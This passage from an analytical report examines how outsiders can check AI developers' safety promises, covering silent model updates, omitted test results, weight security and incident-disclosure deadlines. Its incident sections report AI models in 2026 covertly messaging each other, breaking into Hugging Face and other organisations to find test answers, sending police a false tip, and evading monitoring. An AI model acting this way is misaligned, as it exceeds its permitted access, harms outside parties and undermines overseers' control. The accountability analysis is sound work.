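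Neither number is a failure rate, because neither includes a count of how often people used the agents without trouble. A popular model will collect more reports than an obscure one that fails more often. A developer whose users write a lot on public forums will also look worse than one that serves mainly banks. Testing can't find everything, so some serious failures will appear even after careful releases.

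### Whether users get the model that was tested

Users learn little from test results if the developer later serves them a different model. Developers can retrain a model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives or change the filters around it, without renaming it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call such a change silent if it materially affects what users get and the developer doesn't disclose it.

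The researchers scored nine providers (AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) on 29 questions about how they name, document, test and retire their models. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's hosted service was only partly open during the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

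| What the provider offers | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| A documented way to choose a fixed version | 5 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| Safety results that name the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 |

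OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated versions of the model, such as one from 7 August 2025, and the card doesn't specify which version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Anthropic came closest to fully linking the model it tested to the model it sells. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final version, and customers can request that version by name. But some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means not every figure describes the model on sale. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that requesting the model by name gives them the one it tested.

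None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which exact version its chatbot was using. The same model name can also refer to different systems depending on which company hosts the model. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven such hosting services separately and found that only Together AI disclosed whether it ran models at reduced numerical precision, which saves computing power but can change how a model behaves.

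Outsiders who try to investigate may break their contract with the provider. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader rules against using the service to build competing products. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of these broader rules, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking and to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three specific triggers. A large shift in a model's abilities would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in its behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require the provider to disclose it within a fixed time.

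One person did all the scoring, although a second researcher checked whether the evidence supported each score. The study measured only disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still be serving exactly the model it tested. The researchers warn against treating a low score as evidence of misconduct.

Outsiders can look for changes in a model by sending it a large set of prompts on two dates and working out whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Asking the same question twice isn't enough, because models usually generate their answers partly at random.

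Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 dangerous requests in March and only 75 of the same 100 in June. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur less than once in a hundred comparisons. With only 20 requests, the same difference in refusal rates would not be unusual. But frequent checks produce false alarms. If someone ran one independent check a week for 50 weeks, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

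Even a real change in the model's responses doesn't prove a breach. The developer may have altered a filter, not the model, or made the model safer in ways that these prompts don't measure. Comparing March with June also can't show whether the March model was the one in the safety report. Outsiders can check a hosted open-weight model by running the published weights themselves and comparing the results, but they can compare a closed model only with their own earlier samples.

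### How long the evidence takes to add up

Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a serious failure surfaces after 30% of well-tested releases and 50% of poorly tested ones. Each release with a failure then multiplies the odds of poor testing by 50/30, or 1.67, and each release without one multiplies them by 50/70, or 0.71.

To find how long it takes to reach odds of 20 to 1, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply odds. If the developer really does test poorly, half of its releases will have a serious failure, so each release adds on average

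0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

to the logarithm of the odds. The target is ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 34 releases. By then a careless developer will typically have had 17 serious failures, and a careful one about 10. Outsiders who start out trusting the developer, with only a 10% suspicion of poor testing, would need about 60 releases.

The result depends heavily on how well testing prevents failures.

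| Failures after good testing | Failures after poor testing | Releases needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 147 |
| 30% | 50% | 34 |
| 20% | 50% | 13 |
| 10% | 50% | 6 |

At four releases a year, 34 releases would take more than eight years. Some developers now release models much faster. Gray Swan's list has three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. But models released so close together probably went through much the same tests, so a gap in those tests could affect all three, and outsiders would learn less from them than from three unrelated releases. Over a longer period, a developer may replace its testing team or change its methods, and outsiders could then learn little about current practice from the older evidence.

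Outsiders can act before they are nearly certain of a breach. In the enforcement model, with a discount factor of 0.9, they could withdraw their trust permanently after the first serious failure. That would deter a developer from cutting its tests short only if doing so gained it less than about half of one period's earnings, and a careful developer would lose its customers after about three releases on average. If outsiders wait for 34 releases instead, they will seldom punish a careful developer, but a careless one will have saved money on 34 rounds of testing. If one of those failures does serious harm, it will also be hard to tell negligence from bad luck.

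### How companies respond to outside findings

A developer's response to a problem can also be evidence of how seriously it takes its promises. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined 449 evaluations of AI models that governments, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 of their 1,120 findings as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

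The researchers judged 179 of the 211 findings to be significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found signs that governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the significant risks, because a fix counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly repaired a flaw would therefore fall into the same group as one that did nothing, even though its silence broke no promise unless it had promised to announce its repairs. Outsiders could repeat the original test on the company's next model, but a better result might come from a deliberate repair or from the model being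 more capable overall.

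## Breaches outsiders do not see

Outsiders can test a company's next model to see whether an old flaw is still there, but they have no comparable way to check a large part of what developers have promised, including how a company uses its unreleased models, which test results it leaves out of its reports, how well it guards its model weights and how much it spends on safety work.

### Models in use inside the company

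Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of a risky internal model within 30 days, but only if the company itself judges the risks to be new. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal deployment.

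If OpenAI switched off the monitors for one training run to save computing power, it would release the same product with the same system card, and no customer would notice. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders learned about that gap only when OpenAI explained the attack.

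A developer can also publicize an internal model's successes well before it discloses the model's problems. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. About two months later, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it disclosed that the model had shown "unwanted behavior" in limited internal use, which OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI may have needed the time to investigate, but until that disclosure the public knew only about the model's mathematical work.

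### Test results that never appear

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to report the safety tests they had run on each significant new model. If a developer runs ten tests, gets worrying results on three, and publishes only the seven reassuring ones, its report looks the same as one from a developer that ran only seven tests and published them all.

The two cards deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose a safe model passes each test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 70% of the time (these figures are invented). Suppose also that the tests are independent and that a reader starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

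| | Ran seven tests, published all | Ran ten tests, published seven passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seven published passes, safe model | 70% | 99.9% |
| Chance of seven published passes, dangerous model | 8% | 65% |
| Probability the model is dangerous, given the card | 11% | 39% |

The reader can't tell which column applies. If both kinds of developer are equally common, someone who reads the card should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 30%. The other developer's omissions therefore hurt the honest developer, whose seven passes would otherwise have lowered that estimate to 11%.

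Omitting a result isn't always a breach. A test may have been faulty, or its results may have been useful to an attacker, and the Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would increase risk. A developer could give either explanation for all three missing tests, but outsiders wouldn't know to ask about them.

### Guarding the weights

The White House signatories also promised to restrict unreleased weights to staff who need access and to watch for insider threats. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard meant to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic called this a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require the standard.

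Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. If no theft becomes known, the security may be good, nobody may have tried to get past it, or a thief may have succeeded unnoticed. Companies also have a sound reason to keep the details of their security secret, but this secrecy also protects companies that are careless.

Even if some thefts became public, the risk of exposure would do little to deter developers from skimping on security. Suppose a poorly guarded developer suffers a theft in 10% of years and a well-guarded one in 2%, and that one theft in ten becomes known. Outsiders then see a theft in 1% of years at the poorly guarded developer and 0.2% at the well-guarded one. In the enforcement model, with a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of permanently losing trust would stop a developer from skimping only if skimping saved it less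 than about 7% of a year's earnings.

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's internal security, but the July incident revealed some of OpenAI's. Its models had made progress towards full administrator access to one of its research clusters before an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. OpenAI reported no theft of weights, and the White House promise concerns staff access, so the incident doesn't show that the company broke that promise. OpenAI said afterwards that it was tightening control over access to weights.

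### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team never received close to 20%.

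Although the pledge contains a number, outsiders can't easily check it, because OpenAI never published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or said how it would spread the 20% over the four years. If it had secured 100 units, the pledge was for 20, or 5 a year at an even pace. A team that had received 1 unit after ten months would be well behind that pace, but OpenAI could still say it planned to provide the rest before the four years end in July 2027. It could also count compute used by other teams for alignment research toward the 20%.

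The former staff's accounts are still good evidence that OpenAI didn't treat the pledge as binding in its first year. A company that intended to keep it would hardly have refused the team's requests and then closed the team. Only OpenAI has the figures needed to determine whether it will have broken the pledge's exact terms.

OpenAI's more recent promise of resources is vaguer. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it was investing "significantly more" compute in monitoring, but gave no amount or date. Outsiders can see a company reorganise its safety staff, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, other groups took over the team's duties. Those groups may be doing either more or less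 of that work than the old team did.

### The incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which models being tested or used internally had acted on outside systems.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Developer's public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 21 July |
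| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, about two months later | 9 October |
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | OpenAI, date unclear | 16 September |

In May, OpenAI models in training began leaving messages for one another on a message board, although they were supposed to work separately. A team at the company noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the message board existed or understand what the models' communication meant. Testing resumed, and within days the models were inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The public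 did not learn that the models were OpenAI's until OpenAI (2026) disclosed it five days later, about eight weeks after the team first noticed the problem.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

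Anthropic also changed its description of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation. In September it called Claude's actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope, after finding that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic published that transcript, but outsiders depend on the company's own reading of most of the others.

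Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October and covers less serious cases, some on American government websites. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it might have information about a homicide. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

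### How hidden conduct comes to light

People outside the company sometimes notice the effects, as Hugging Face did. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents that two outside testing partners had identified. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with posts. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI hadn't announced this because it saw the wiki as another instance of behaviour it had already documented. But outsiders notice a breach this way only if someone is both affected and alert, and a skipped safety test or a missing fifth of the computing budget affects nobody at first.

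More often in 2026, the company itself told the public. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to tell. This is true of Anthropic but only partly true of OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it. A clearer case is OpenAI's admission, described in the community news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, that it had accidentally broken its own policy by grading the written reasoning of several released GPT-5 models during training. Such grading could in theory teach a model to hide what it is thinking, though OpenAI found no clear evidence of harm. Customers could not have discovered the mistake without the admission.

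Insiders are the main source of information on promises about resources, as the compute pledge shows. They can also correct the public's sense of how unusual an incident is. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot" and who contrasted that with "related incidents" inside the company. Talking to reporters is risky for current staff. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists media leaks as an example of misconduct.

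Journalists can also uncover a hidden fact by asking the company, as when Google told TIME that the UK's testers had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. But journalists have to know what to ask, and the company has to answer, which Google at first did not do.

### Which of these broke a promise

Most of the 2026 incidents didn't break any promise described so far. None of those promises guaranteed that a model would never escape from a test. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that there was no internet access, but hadn't assured the public of this. The false police tip was embarrassing and potentially harmful, but Anthropic hadn't promised that its models would never do such a thing. These incidents mainly show how long serious events can go unnoticed.

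The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public about how it controlled such tests. If so, OpenAI deceived the public about its existing practices, even if it broke no promise about the future. No court has ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI's silence about the wiki doesn't appear to have been a breach either. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and within fifteen days for serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki fits neither category cleanly, and that such reports go to the authorities, not the public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover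 these events.

The stronger candidates for real breaches attracted less attention. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning, which contradicted its own policy. This was a breach if the company had presented that policy to the public as a commitment. The compute pledge was public, and OpenAI probably failed to honour it as most people would have understood it. Neither failure hurt outsiders in a way they could notice.

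### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which models pursue goals or use methods their developers didn't intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to a track. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, mostly those involving third parties, take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

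Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI meets a deadline of six business days because they don't see when it starts. Suppose a model misbehaves in March, an engineer notices in July and flags it in August, and OpenAI publishes a report six business days later. OpenAI has met its target even though the report comes five months after the event. If nobody flags the case, no deadline applies. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI put a case on the slower track because it was complex or embarrassing.

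OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the six reports that came with it cover behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

Readers also can't tell how OpenAI chose those six, and both it and Anthropic have far more cases to choose from. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Axios report, published ten days later, that the two companies and some independent researchers were working through tens of thousands of cases of models slipping past guardrails or trying to evade monitoring. Most caused no known harm, many were failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A company could leave the worst cases out of what it publishes, just as it could leave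 three failed tests out of a model card.

The deadlines are more useful inside the company. An employee who flags a case knows the date, so the person most likely to complain can tell when a target is missed, even if customers cannot. If the team that noticed the message board had flagged it by the end of May, a report within 12 business days would have come out in mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That report could have made a difference if the reviewers had recognised how serious the case was, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do in July.

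OpenAI also says that, under the framework, it favours disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters. This is an improvement on rules that apply only after serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

### What an admission should cost

If outsiders punish a developer as harshly for admitting a breach as for being caught, the developer will stop admitting breaches. In the enforcement model's rare-leak case, a hidden breach has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure costs the developer 9 times what it earns in a period. Staying silent therefore costs it 0.45 of a period's earnings on average, and it will confess only if confessing costs less.

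| Cost of admitting a breach | What the developer does afterwards | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the same as exposure | Keeps quiet | 0.45 |
| 1 | Keeps quiet | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | Admits it | 0.4 |
| Nothing | Admits it | 0 |

The case for leniency toward developers that report their own breaches is that outsiders can cut the punishment by more than 95% and lose almost no deterrence, because they would hardly ever have imposed the full punishment. In return, they learn about the breach and can protect themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made essentially this argument about law enforcement in 1994.

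The objection is that a small penalty for confessing encourages breaches. A developer that gains 0.42 from skipping a test would have run it under the old arrangement, but if the penalty for admitting the breach is 0.4, it skips the test and apologises. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, resisted the praise for OpenAI's July disclosure for a related reason, saying "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," according to Common Dreams.

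The objection is much stronger if the breach was likely to become public anyway. With a 30% chance of exposure, the expected penalty for silence would be 2.7, so a penalty of only 0.4 for admitting the breach would remove most of the deterrent. Companies should get no credit for admitting that a report was late, since anyone can see the date. Leniency makes most sense for breaches that outsiders were unlikely to find, and for companies that come forward before anyone else starts investigating. Anthropic's July report comes closer to meeting these conditions than OpenAI's, which followed Hugging Face's announcement.

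Freedman and Hadfield gave both companies credit for disclosing, but Representative Casar's office (2026) told OpenAI that its answers about the incidents were insufficient and complained that it hadn't released its logs. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Brinsa notes that the investigation began before OpenAI's July disclosure, but expects published incident reports to become evidence in it. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish as little as possible.

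Yet both companies continued to disclose incidents into the autumn. They may have done so on principle, but the calculation could also explain it. Each discovery by an outsider makes other incidents more likely to come out, which makes staying silent riskier. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI published its framework soon after the wiki story broke.

Treating companies harshly when they admit breaches also gives them a reason not to look for any. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched 141,006 test runs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further searches, which found more misconfigurations but no further harm to outside systems from the tests they covered. A rival that never searched its records would have no incidents to admit, so it would rank above Anthropic on a list ordered by fewest admitted incidents.

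## What visible conduct and silence reveal about hidden conduct

When outsiders can't see whether a developer kept a promise, they could still treat its silence as a sign that it didn't, or judge its hidden conduct by its visible conduct. If either inference were reliable, a developer could lose trust for breaking a promise even though nobody observed the breach.

### Assuming the worst about silence

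Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a seller may be unable to hide poor quality by staying silent. Suppose a shop sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep the number quiet, but can't lie about it. If a box held three apples, the seller would get a better price by saying "at least three" than by saying nothing. A buyer who hears nothing can therefore conclude that the box is empty. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Sellers can foresee this, so they do best to tell buyers the true number.

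Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters.

If the argument held for safety promises, it would make hidden breaches checkable. Every developer that kept a promise would prove that it had, so only those that broke it would stay silent. In the enforcement model, silence would be a bad signal with a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

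The argument holds only if outsiders can verify what a firm discloses, disclosure places little burden on the firm, and the audience knows that the firm has the information.

| Premise | Weight security | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can verify disclosures | No, unless they can inspect the company's systems | Partly, by repeating tests on a released model |
| Disclosure is cheap | Only in general terms, because details help attackers | Usually, though some results could help attackers or invite lawsuits |
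| The audience knows the firm has the information | Yes for its precautions, no for thefts it may have missed | Only if it knows which tests the firm ran |

The main problem with claims about weight security is that they are hard to verify. Grossman contrasts a jeweller who states a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's statement that only staff who need the model weights can access them is more like the doctor's claim. A careless developer could publish the same statement, so a careful one gains little by publishing it.

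*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that revealing internal security and monitoring practices could create security problems. If this risk leads careful developers to stay silent as often as careless ones do, outsiders can't use silence to tell them apart.

Grossman proposed warranties for cases where sellers can't easily prove quality. A car maker may be unable to show how well it built a car, but it can offer to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should be suspicious if it won't. The warranty works because drivers notice breakdowns. A developer could offer to pay for any theft of its weights, but the offer would cost a careless developer very little if neither it nor its customers would notice most thefts.

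### Hiding bad results among tests that never happened

Test results come closer to meeting the premises, because outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is public. The main difficulty is that readers don't know which tests the developer ran. Milgrom's model assumes that a buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledged was an extreme assumption. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without it, firms with bad news can keep quiet and pass for firms that have no news.

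Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), with every score equally likely. Readers trust a developer more the higher they expect its score to be. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to publish, and one that ran it can publish the true score or stay silent. The table shows which scores a developer would hide.

| Readers' estimate of the chance that the developer ran the test | Scores it would hide |
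|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None |

In the 90% row, developers that never ran the test would have scored 50 on average, and those hiding a score average 12. The average for all silent developers is 24, so a developer that scored below 24 is better off staying silent. If outsiders have even a 1% doubt about whether the test took place, a developer can hide the worst scores, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

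A list of the tests a developer ran would therefore help outsiders, even without the results. Milgrom also analysed a salesman who can present only some of the data because the buyer can't take in any more. The salesman presents the most favourable figures, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a reader who knew that a developer had run ten comparable tests and published seven scores could infer that the missing three were no better than the worst of the seven.

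Readers can also check whether a developer's unannounced changes mostly move its policy in one direction. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, distinguishes this directional silence from uneven silence. Carelessness could explain uneven silence, since the people who write a list of changes may record the ones they intended and overlook others. It would be a poor explanation if most of a company's unannounced changes weakened its policy.

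### Why so many companies stay silent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that most companies stay silent about safety, which few would do if audiences assumed the worst of silence. The index used public information available by the end of 2025 to document 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Across eight safety topics, 135 of the 240 entries were empty.

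The burden of disclosure can't explain all of this. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Developers had published capability benchmarks for nine agents, often without any safety evaluation. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

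These figures overstate the silence of some companies, because the index counts only information about the agent, and a developer may have published thorough tests of the underlying model. Silence also isn't always a breach. HubSpot and Zapier, for example, have agents in the index but didn't sign the White House or Seoul commitments.

When silence is this common, a buyer learns little about any one company from its silence. Suppose that half of the 30 agents are poorly tested and that the five with published safety results are all well tested. Then 15 of the 25 silent agents are poorly tested, so the chance that a silent agent is poorly tested is 60%, compared with 50% for all 30. A buyer who refused to deal with silent companies would also have few left to choose from.

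Model developers behave in a similar way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. It attributes this to commercial incentives, since good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing risks could lead to lawsuits from customers who suffer harm.

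A company may withhold security details because publishing them could help thieves, a danger that careful and careless companies share. It may withhold test results for fear of lawsuits, which are more likely when the results are bad, so a company that stays silent for this reason probably has more to hide. Missing test results are therefore more suspicious than missing security details.

Customers also need a reason to act on their suspicion. Grossman's buyers pay less for a box of apples when the seller won't say how many it holds, because they bear the loss if it is short. Customers bear little of the harm from some broken safety promises, such as skipped tests for biological risks, so they may pay full price even if they correctly infer that the developer broke its promise.

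Researchers such as Abraham and Bucknall warn against inferring misconduct from missing documentation. This is fair to companies with innocent reasons for silence, but it also means a company with something to hide can expect the same benefit of the doubt.

### Judging hidden conduct by the visible record

Outsiders could also infer that a company that publishes its reports on time probably guards its weights well too. The strength of that inference depends on how much careful and careless companies differ in their visible conduct.

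The figures in this example are invented. Suppose half of all firms are careful. Careful firms keep a checkable promise 95% of the time, and careless ones keep it 80% of the time, because publishing a document by a deadline isn't very hard. Suppose also that careful firms keep a hidden promise 90% of the time and careless ones only 40%.

| Visible record | Chance that the firm is careful | Chance that it keeps the hidden promise |
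|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 65% |
| One promise kept | 54% | 67% |
| One promise broken | 20% | 50% |
| Ten kept in a row | 85% | 82% |
| Ten kept, then one broken | 58% | 69% |

A kept promise, such as a report published on time, is weak evidence that a firm is careful, because most careless firms would have kept it too. A missed deadline or other breach is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because a careless firm is four times as likely as a careful one to commit it. A firm needs about eight more kept promises to offset a single breach.

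Inferring hidden conduct from visible conduct helps outsiders decide whom to trust, but it doesn't necessarily deter hidden breaches. A developer that switches off its internal monitoring but still publishes every report on time loses no trust, because outsiders are judging it on conduct that hasn't changed. The inference does make visible breaches more damaging to a developer. In the table, a firm that misses one deadline after ten kept promises also loses a good deal of outsiders' confidence in its hidden conduct.

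The threat of losing public trust can deter hidden breaches only if the carelessness that causes them also causes visible ones. This could happen if the same small compliance team tracks publication deadlines and reviews who can reach the weights. A company that cut the team would save money on both tasks, but its rate of visible breaches would rise from 5% to 20%. In the enforcement model, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a permanent loss of trust after the first visible breach, the threat would deter the cut unless it saved more than 93% of a period's earnings. If the company could keep the people who publish reports and dismiss only those who review access, the threat would not deter it from doing so.

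Companies that know how outsiders judge them also have a reason to keep visible promises while neglecting hidden ones. Once customers treat on-time reports as a sign of good security, a careless company can look careful by hiring someone to meet deadlines. If careless firms kept 94% of their checkable promises, one kept promise would leave the chance that a firm is careful at about 50%, and one breach would lower it only to 45%. Visible promises are most informative when a careless company would struggle to keep them. Detailed test results are better evidence than a report published on time, since a company can't honestly publish them without running the tests.

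Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that visible and hidden conduct are closely related. OpenAI published a system card with its preview of GPT-5.6 in June, but its monitoring didn't cover the kind of tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, but it didn't find its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Both companies may still have been more careful than rivals that published less and never searched, and two cases are too few to establish how strong the connection is.

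### When rewarding visible work draws effort away

Pressure to keep visible promises could make hidden conduct worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

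Whether the critics are right depends on how work on one task affects the cost of working on the other. Suppose that employers can measure one task accurately and the other not at all, and that workers do some of each. The best reward for a unit of work on the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder each extra unit of work on one task makes further work on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder each extra unit of unmeasured work makes further unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. The table sets B₁ at 1.

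| Effect of one more unit of visible work on hidden work | Best reward if hidden work is equally valuable | Best reward if hidden work is twice as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit less | 0.5 | 0 |
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| Half a unit more | 1.5 | 2 |

When the visible task competes with the hidden one, the employer should reward the visible task less than it is worth, and sometimes not at all. The reward should exceed the task's worth when the two support each other, because it also encourages hidden work that nobody could pay for directly.

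Two tasks at an AI developer conflict when the same people have to do both in a fixed time. In the three weeks before a release, a researcher who is writing the system card can't also look for new ways to break the model. A long list of required sections in the card could also lead a team to run many shallow tests instead of a few thorough ones. The conflict is weaker over a year, because the company can hire more people.

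Other tasks support each other. To publish a test result, a developer first has to run the test. To state how many employees can reach the weights, it has to list them, and may find people who no longer need access. Outsiders who want better hidden conduct should focus their pressure on promises of this kind. Requests for long documents that a company can write without learning anything about its models are more likely to divert effort from hidden work.

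Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without being paid extra for it. This assumption matters most in their example of a home renovation, where the client can check the completion date but not the quality of the work. If the job is worthless without careful work, and working faster leaves less time for care, the client should offer no bonus for finishing early. The contractor will still take some care. If the contractor would take no care without a reward, removing the bonus would achieve nothing.

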